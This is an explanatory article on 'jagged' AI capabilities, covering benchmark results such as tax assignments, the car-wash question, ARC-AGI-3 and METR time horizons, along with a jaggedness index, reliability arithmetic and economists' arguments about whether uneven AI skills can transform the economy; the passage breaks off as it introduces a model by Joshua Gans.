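# Jagged AI capabilities and whether they are enough to transform the economy

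## What "jagged" capability means and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence systems have jagged capabilities, meaning that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human one. A person who can do research mathematics can nearly always also read a clock and follow a company handbook. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, skill at mathematics has not guaranteed skill at the other two tasks. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about what this means for the economy. Some expect firms to rearrange work around the weaknesses, so that the strengths alone bring very large changes. Others expect that people will still be needed in nearly every job, firm and research project because the models will be unreliable at a few steps, however good they become at the rest.

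Among models of late 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 81.6% on Surge AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems but passed 4.8% of its attempts at professional tax assignments. The tax assignments come from *DAYJOB*, a set of tests by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. *DAYJOB* includes 50 of these assignments, spanning 1,789 files. An agent (a model that can open files and operate software) has to go through a client's records, notice issues the client may have overlooked, and produce the finished work. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts.

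Tax work is not easy, but far more people can do it than can do research mathematics. The two percentages are also not directly comparable. An attempt at a tax assignment passed only if it scored at least 95% on the marking scheme, so a model could get most steps right and still fail nearly every assignment. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in tests that models fail. Even so, the result means that very little of the finished tax work met a professional standard without repair.

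Failures at tasks people can do without training are better known, but examples of them go out of date sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the best model's 50.1% accuracy at reading analog clocks. People score 90.7% on the same clock test, according to its source, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. The most famous failure is advising people to walk when they need to take their car somewhere nearby. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. The Indian Express reported that they told him to walk. A version about a car wash spread from a post on the social network Mastodon; according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person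 who posted it had tried four chatbots, and all of them answered "walk".

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car-wash question ten times in early 2026. Five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive", so the question is somewhat harder for humans than its fame suggests.

Newer models mostly get it right. Opper's *I want to wash my car* polled four models in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still answered "walk". In a later Opper poll, from no later than early September, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 all answered "drive". That poll took one answer from each model and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence on the repair shop question is more limited. In June, Opper gave five models a Japanese version that left out the distance. All five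 settled on taking the car, but one did so only after changing its answer in response to the others' arguments.

This kind of error persisted in the models of spring 2026, even after the original example stopped producing it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise among numerical details, such as a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12, avoided the error in 54.8% of cases, and eight models stayed below 30%. The researchers selected items that made models fail, so these rates do not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the misleading framing, the models could often supply the common-sense knowledge they had failed to apply.

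*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines how this happens. It uses a score, s = log p(walk) − log p(drive), where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer; a score of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive". The researchers varied the distance to the car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. A model that treated the presence of the car as a requirement would prefer "drive" to the car wash at every distance, but none of the seven models did. Their scores followed the same S-shaped curve over distance in both cases, and the car-wash goal only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. The goal therefore acted as one factor alongside distance, and at 100 metres six of the seven models still preferred "walk".

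A model's settings also affect its results. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), Christopher Horrocks found that four GPT models failed the carwash question with "thinking" (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers) switched off, and that three of the four passed with it on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on gamelike puzzles that untrained people can solve. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, scored low on the puzzles until OpenAI let it retain its earlier reasoning and condense its long history of moves. A measured weakness therefore depends on the model's settings and surrounding software as well as the model itself, and an argument about the economy that relies on one failed question will soon be out of date.

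### Where the term comes from

The observation that machine abilities are uneven is older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that natural selection had worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and fail to notice how much computation they take; abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are bad at it. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and it implies that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Moravec contrasted reasoning with physical skills, but the newer unevenness also appears among desk-work tasks.

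Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues named this unevenness in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. Some consultants did 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated as much as 40% better. The others analysed a business case and had to combine a spreadsheet with remarks in interview notes to reach the right recommendation. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those with GPT-4. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the average drop as 19 percentage points and notes that some wrong answers from AI look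 credible.

The researchers designed the second exercise so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The 19-point drop therefore does not measure the average harm from relying on AI, and the model is now more than three years old. The finding more likely to last is that skilled professionals did not reliably tell which side of the frontier a task was on.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, popularised "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that some things work extremely well while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express credits Karpathy with the term, while *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, by the Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner, traces it to the consultant study. The two attributions fit slightly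 different phrases. Toner describes a frontier where, among tasks that seem about equally hard to us, some lie well inside what AI can do, some on the edge, and some outside.

### Tasks, workflows and jobs

Claims about automation often shift between larger and smaller units of work. For example, to complete a company's annual accounts, someone collects the invoices and bank records, matches them against the ledger, makes the year-end adjustments (depreciation, unpaid bills, doubtful debts), drafts the statements, computes the tax, obtains the directors' approval and files the accounts with the public register.

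A *task* is one unit of work with a checkable result. Matching the bank statement to the ledger is a task because the two balances either agree or do not. A *workflow* is the ordered set of tasks behind one product, such as all the steps from the first invoice to the filed accounts. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one worker. An accountant may handle the year-end adjustments for thirty clients, and also chase missing receipts, train a junior and reassure a client who is upset about a tax bill. This job includes tasks from many workflows, each of which also involves people in other jobs. Automating one task can leave the job in place, as when the pocket calculator took over accountants' arithmetic but did not replace accountants. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told The Indian Express that most jobs involve a mix of tasks, and that AI will automate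 some and leave others.

*End-to-end automation* means carrying out a whole workflow with no person doing, repairing or checking any step. If a model prepares a company's accounts flawlessly and an accountant reads them through once, the workflow is not automated end to end. UK company law requires the board to approve the accounts and a director to sign the balance sheet, so even a perfect system could not meet this standard unless Parliament changed the law.

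When AI falls short on part of a job, the loss in productivity may be small or large. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of accounts takes 40 hours of human work. If AI does everything except a four-hour review, the same staff can produce ten times as many accounts. But if the errors look plausible and could be anywhere, the reviewer may have to redo much of the work. If the review takes 30 hours, the same staff can produce only a third more accounts, even though AI performs the same tasks in both cases.

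### What would count as transformation

"Transforming the economy" covers at least three different outcomes, and people who disagree about jagged AI sometimes have different ones in mind.

The most ambitious outcome is much faster growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that grows by 30% doubles in under three. That increase in growth would rival the Industrial Revolution's. Another outcome is that machines do most paid work. OpenAI's charter suggests this when it defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though a system could outperform people at a job without replacing them in it. The most modest outcome is that some sectors are remade. Accountancy or software might end up with different firms, prices and staffing while hospitals and building sites change little.

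None of these guarantees the others. If a country spends 1% of its income on accounting, making accounting free would save it at most 1% of its income on what it now buys, even if the profession becomes unrecognisable. Output could also rise sharply while people still did most of the paid work, if they moved into the tasks that machines did badly.

Two early accounts of how AI could transform society did not require human-like AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system that lacks many human abilities can qualify. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that are each built for a bounded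 task. Together they could do nearly everything people want done, including developing further services. No single system would need to be equally capable at everything, because a different service could cover each gap. Whether people can build a service for every gap is a central question in the present dispute.

### The two arguments

The case that uneven competence is enough runs as follows.

1. AI does a large share of economically valuable tasks well.
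2. People can arrange work so that the remaining tasks do not limit output.
3. The resulting gain is large enough to count as transformation.

The case against also has three premises.

1. Useful output needs every task in the workflow.
2. AI stays unreliable at some of those tasks.
3. Firms can neither remove these tasks nor hand them cheaply to people.

The second set of premises implies that the weak tasks cap output, whatever happens to the strong ones. The first premise is strictest in O-ring production, where the qualities of all tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the product. In weaker forms, more of one task can make up for less of another, which loosens the cap.

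Both sides can accept that AI is very good at many valuable tasks, and even that it will remain bad at some. Toner suggests that this unevenness may well last, and says in the same talk that AI could be very disruptive in the short run. The people she argues with reject the idea that the unevenness will last. Some of them expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does, so that firms need not adapt at all. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. If either group is right, the gaps will close and how to work around them will matter much less.

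If the gaps last, whether AI transforms the economy depends on how hard they are to work around, which is better judged from the details of particular jobs than from general principles. Toner describes a colleague who manages grant money at her university. The job involves using several awkward portals, reading guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call when something fails. None of this is extremely demanding intellectually. An optimist about redesign would replace the portals with one clean system and let AI run it. A sceptic would answer that the university has had years to replace them and has not, and that a tool built for its quirks would be of little use elsewhere.

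The answer also depends on which kind of transformation is meant. Accountancy could be remade even if a four-hour human review were still required, because the business would need far fewer people for the same output. But the review would seriously limit sustained rapid growth. After the initial tenfold gain, the number of finished accounts could rise only as fast as the total hours qualified reviewers work, unless the review kept getting shorter.

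## How uneven today's models are, and whether the gaps close

People will spend less time reviewing AI's work if its weak spots shrink with each new model. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a "jaggedness index" to track whether this happens. The index measures how much a model's lead or deficit relative to people varies across several tasks.

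For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score. They divide the result by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. This gives a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below average. They then clip extreme values at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot dominate the result. The index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

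J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average of the clipped scores. J is zero when a model is equally far from the human average on every task, even if it is far below that average on all of them.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest for strong American school students, marked out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

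| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8 points) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so z = 2.29 | 75%, so z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model scores higher on both tests, and its performance is more even because it improved more at the puzzles than at the mathematics.

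Two tests are too few to show whether Gemini became less jagged in general, and adding one task can reverse the trend. Suppose we add a task on which both models score −3, the lower limit, such as learning a new job over several months. The index is then 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model is more jagged.

The index also depends on the choice of human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from students good enough to enter the contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would be 2.01 and 1.27 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. The tests also have ceilings, so a model with full marks on both would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of only 0.47. It would look smooth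 even if it failed at other tasks.

The economic effects also depend on which tasks a system does badly, which a single number doesn't show. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who can do the tasks the systems do badly. They expect smoother systems to have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then perhaps to replace workers quickly. Nobody has yet used the index to test this against employment data.

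### Why training leaves gaps

The most common explanation for uneven skills is that developers can improve a skill fastest when a computer can check the results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, millions of times at little cost. A program that judges whether a letter to an upset client has the right tone is much harder to write.

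On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says this explanation of the fast gains in mathematics and coding is plausible. He adds that models also write essays very well, probably because developers first trained them on huge collections of human writing. Plentiful examples can therefore make up for the lack of an automatic check, but many jobs have neither the examples nor the check. Developers can pay experts to write marking schemes for tax returns or legal memos, but they need a separate scheme for each kind of work.

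Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the general idea into mathematics. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on some training objective. A skill improves at a given step only to the extent that the same adjustment happens to help it. If Cᵢ is performance at skill i, the gain is approximately

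ΔCᵢ ≈ −η⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩

where η is the size of the step, g is the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which the skill improves fastest. The angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree, and the minus sign is there because training moves against g.

A skill that the training objective barely rewards will therefore barely improve. If long-term consistency has a hundredth of the weight of predicting the next word, a skill that depends only on consistency gets about a hundredth of the push it would get if the two were weighted equally. Training budgets are also limited, so effort spent on one skill is unavailable for others. The exception is when skills are "coupled", meaning that the adjustments that improve one also improve the other. Coupling can also be negative, so that training one skill damages the other.

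The paper reports no experiments, and its proof doesn't fully support its main theorem, which is that uneven training effort guarantees uneven gains, apart from small errors. If legal drafting gets twice as much effort as algebra but responds half as readily, both skills improve by the same amount. The conclusion holds only if skills respond about equally to training, which has to be tested empirically. The idea of coupling is more useful, because much of the disagreement about jagged AI is about how strongly mathematics and coding are coupled to everything else.

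### One ability or many

Some statistical studies suggest that models' abilities are strongly linked. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single number per model accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in scores across a set of standard tests. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one. Both studies used models that are now old.

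Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) found a looser connection between two skills that seem closely related in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*. They asked 30 model variants for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible in response to general questions and to 155 scientific ones. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.76, so a straight-line relationship would account for about 58% of the variation. OpenAI's models kept improving on the general questions but levelled off on the scientific ones, where Anthropic's models did relatively better. The strongest models also varied most from question to question. Some of that is expected, because the number of ideas had no upper limit and a higher average leaves more room for variation.

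A strong common factor would not make AI's abilities humanlike, because these studies compare models with each other, while jaggedness is measured against people. If three models scored 80%, 85% and 90% in mathematics and 20%, 25% and 30% at reading clocks, one number would rank them perfectly on both tests, yet all three would be far more uneven than a person. The correlations also do not show that learning mathematics helps a model with other work. A company with a larger budget can train its models more on everything, so they would lead at unrelated skills even if learning one did not help with another.

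Hanson doubts that training AI in mathematics and coding will make it much better at other work. He argues that a country could sensibly choose its best mathematics students for its most important jobs, since people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well. But a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold mathematical consulting to the world would not get rich, because demand for the consulting is small and the training would not make people enough better at other jobs. He thinks training AI in mathematics and coding is more like training that country's people than like selecting good students.

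Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply a large shared stock of particular methods faster and more reliably. Another possibility is that they have better general methods of learning, which an AI could acquire in one area and use everywhere. If Hanson is right, even an explosive improvement in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread widely through the economy, because the AI would not learn other jobs much faster.

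Hanson also notes that the total pay of software engineers has not noticeably risen. He would expect it to have risen if AI had made them much more productive. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replies that many engineers recognised the benefits of AI agents only about a year ago, and that firms have not had an end-of-year review since. Higher productivity would raise total pay only if demand for software grew enough to offset the fewer hours each program takes. Pay is also evidence about whether gains in coding have reached the economy, and only weak evidence about whether skill at coding helps a model learn accountancy.

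### Ordinary job tasks

Mathematics contests and puzzles cover only a small part of the work people do for a living. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT tested models on a much wider range of work. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might cut the time required by at least 10%. GPT-4 selected 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote realistic scenarios for them, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task.

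The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to each scenario, without being told that AI had written them. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings covering over 3,000 tasks. A revision with data up to July has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

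In the revision, 60% of answers scored at least 7 out of 9, meaning a manager would accept them without edits as "minimally sufficient". About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and a little over a quarter were of superior quality. These averages include weak and outdated models, so the best models of the time did better.

Mertens and colleagues at MIT contrast two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding at them within a short time. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually at short and long tasks alike. Which pattern occurs depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that making a task ten times as long would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. Data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems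 can complete, imply a much steeper fall, to about 34%. METR's tasks were mostly in software and research, which Mertens and colleagues think may explain much of the disagreement.

Success also varied less between kinds of work than the contrast between mathematics and clock reading might suggest. It ranged from 49.8% in legal occupations to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study counted only tasks at least partly based on text. But averages over groups of occupations can hide large differences between tasks. A 60% success rate could mean that a model always succeeds at 60% of tasks, or that it succeeds at every task 60% of the time.

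The March version projected that by 2029 models would complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80 to 95% of the time. The July revision projects 88 to 97% by 2030 at the same standard, and 85 to 96% at average quality. Both projections assume the recent trend will continue, and Mertens and colleagues regard them as upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow. They estimate that in 2025 the longest tasks the best models could do with 80% success took people only about five minutes.

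Near-perfect performance would take longer. The projection assumes that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year. Improving from 60% to 90% multiplies the odds by 6, from 1.5 to 9, while improving from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, so the second improvement would take about a third longer.

"Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard for much professional work, and the design removes many of the difficulties of a real job, such as finding the relevant file, noticing that a document is out of date or asking a colleague what the client wants. Surge AI's tax assignments do require searching through many files, and even much newer models rarely passed them. Stricter marking explains some of the difference, but the two results also suggest that models are much better at answering a well-prepared question than at preparing one.

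### A gap that has nearly closed

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a weakness can shrink. This is the set of gamelike puzzles on which OpenAI's change of settings had a large effect. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People solved all 135 environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April revision of its paper gives a best score of 0.50%.

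*OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the blogger Alberto, lists the ARC-AGI-3 scores that followed as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September using ARC Prize's standard setup. That setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and is the fairest basis for comparing models from different companies. With settings like those OpenAI had used for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

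The scoring makes the rise look steeper than the underlying improvement. The score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, and halving its actions quadruples its score. The human standard is also high, since it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than that player would score about 63%. Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels.

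People can disagree about how much of a score to credit to the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects software built for the test. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with purpose-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An employer can use general settings for any job, but would have to pay for new purpose-built software whenever the work changed.

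The improvement may not extend to other puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

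Astra's methods are some evidence against Hanson's view. ARC Prize found that the model described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track them and plan its moves. It seems to have applied a mathematician's or programmer's habit to a visual puzzle. But it failed nearly all its attempts at Surge AI's tax assignments, so whatever carried over to the games carried over much less well to tax.

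Later models are also uneven. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* gives Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 99.7% on a test of handling very long inputs and 68.9% on an index of finance, coding, legal and tax work. Professional work leaves more room for improvement than long inputs do, though the 31-point gap doesn't measure jaggedness because the scales differ.

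### Whether a growing frontier swallows the gaps

The writer Tomas Pueyo thinks such weaknesses will stop mattering because human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing rapidly. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study of consultants, describes this view in *The Shape of AI*, a post on One Useful Thing. On this view, AI may remain worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that will hardly matter once it runs vending machines better than any person.

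This view is compatible with permanent jaggedness. If all of a model's z-scores rose by one, with none reaching the limit, the jaggedness index would stay the same even though the model had improved at everything. Pueyo predicts that even the lowest scores will eventually pass the human level. Gemini's rise from −1.02 to 0.47 on visual puzzles fits this prediction, as does the progress on ARC-AGI-3.

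Mollick replies that some human abilities may stay out of reach for a long time, and that small gaps can prevent a system from working alone. His main example is a project in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and software, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. In two days it did what would traditionally take about 12 work-years, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Mollick says that these problems caused less than 1% of the errors, but that a person still had to deal with them.

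He also expects developers to concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electrical systems developed, called such a lagging part a "reverse salient". Mollick's recent example is image generation. Models could already summarise a book for a presentation, but they had to write code to produce the slides, which limited the results. Once Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw legible text and detailed pictures, a model could make each slide as a single image. This one improvement made many existing abilities more useful, though users still could not edit the slides.

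Reverse salients therefore give some support to both sides. They explain why a weakness that has lasted for years can disappear within months, as Pueyo would expect. But as Mollick points out, each advance has so far exposed more work that people need to do. Some of that work has little to do with AI's abilities. Even if promising drugs are discovered faster, for example, clinical trials still take time because patients have to enrol and the drugs have to take effect.

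Mollick considers memory the most persistent weakness, since models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do. Software can partly compensate. At the highest reasoning effort, preserving Astra's earlier reasoning raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 98.6%, but that only helped it remember what had happened within a game. An accountant who has worked for a client for five years knows which supplier always invoices late and which director loses receipts. A model can look these things up if somebody has written them down, but it does not learn them from doing the accounts.

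## Doing a task sometimes and doing it reliably

People call AI jagged both when a model cannot do a task and when it does the task only some of the time. In Wunderlich's car-wash test, 33 models failed every time and 15 gave both right and wrong answers. If a model always fails at a task, an employer can give that task to a person. But if it succeeds eight times out of ten, someone has to check all ten results to find the two bad ones. *Reliability* is how often a system succeeds at a task it can do, over repeated runs and ordinary variations. Long workflows need a great deal of it.

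### How small errors add up

Suppose a workflow has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the odds at any other, the chance of getting the whole workflow right is pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
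| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks that come out right, even though the difference looks small on a test.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a system prepares accounts for 20 clients, with 20 steps for each. It gets every step right for 19 clients and every step wrong for the last, whose records are in an unfamiliar format. Its success rate per step is 95%, and it completes 95% of the workflows correctly, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. For a given average success rate, fewer workflows fail when errors cluster in a few of them than when errors are scattered across all of them. Clustered errors are also easier to avoid once someone notices what the bad cases have in common.

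The formula also holds only if nobody fixes errors. If the system or a colleague catches and fixes a fraction r of them, the failure rate at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). Fixing 80% of the errors in a system that is right 95% of the time is equivalent to raising its success rate to 99%. Errors are easier to catch at some steps than at others. A bank reconciliation that fails to balance reveals a mistake at once, while a poor judgement about a doubtful debt may stay hidden until the customer fails to pay. Repeated attempts, voting between several answers and human checks can all raise the share of errors caught, but they add to the cost of the task.

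### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR has the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

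METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). A small β means a shallow curve and a wide gap between the two horizons.

A model with a constant failure rate is equally likely to go wrong in every minute's worth of work. Its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in the table above, so its 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8)/ln 2, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so a constant failure rate would give it an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle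 some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.5 was therefore much better than older models at long tasks, but not much more dependable at short ones.

A mixture of tasks could produce such a gap. Suppose 70% of tasks suit the model and the rest do not. Within each group, the chance of failure per minute of task is constant, but the 50% horizon is ten hours for suitable tasks and 20 minutes for unsuitable ones. The model then completes 87% of suitable two-hour tasks and less than 2% of unsuitable ones. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 291 minutes and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, close to the figures for Opus 4.5. Failures on unsuitable tasks bring average success below 80% even when tasks are fairly short, but the model completes enough of the suitable ones to keep the average above 50% for tasks of up to nearly five hours.

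METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results over repeated runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5's time horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, a model would succeed six times out of six on only about one task in 64. GPT-5's overall success rate of about half therefore reflected both tasks it consistently failed and unreliability on others.

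The fitting method also contributed to the gap for Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves too shallow, which had generally lowered the 80% horizons. The corrected method is still sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would predict nearly four hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours because the curve became steeper. Much of the gap therefore depends on failures at tasks that people finish in minutes. Those failures were real, and a firm using the model would have to deal with them.

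The test has too few long tasks to measure newer models reliably. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set had 228 tasks after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A few tasks can therefore change a result considerably. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven.

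Most firms would want more than 80% reliability before they left an agent unsupervised, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about ten minutes. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, so little can be inferred from the published horizons about performance at 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

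Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. A model whose work mixes programming with clicking through an old accounting system could therefore fail at the clicking even if it could handle much longer programming tasks.

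### What it is worth to know where the holes are

If people knew in advance which tasks a model would fail, they could do those tasks themselves. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out how much this knowledge is worth to users who can see a model's average quality but not which tasks it will fail.

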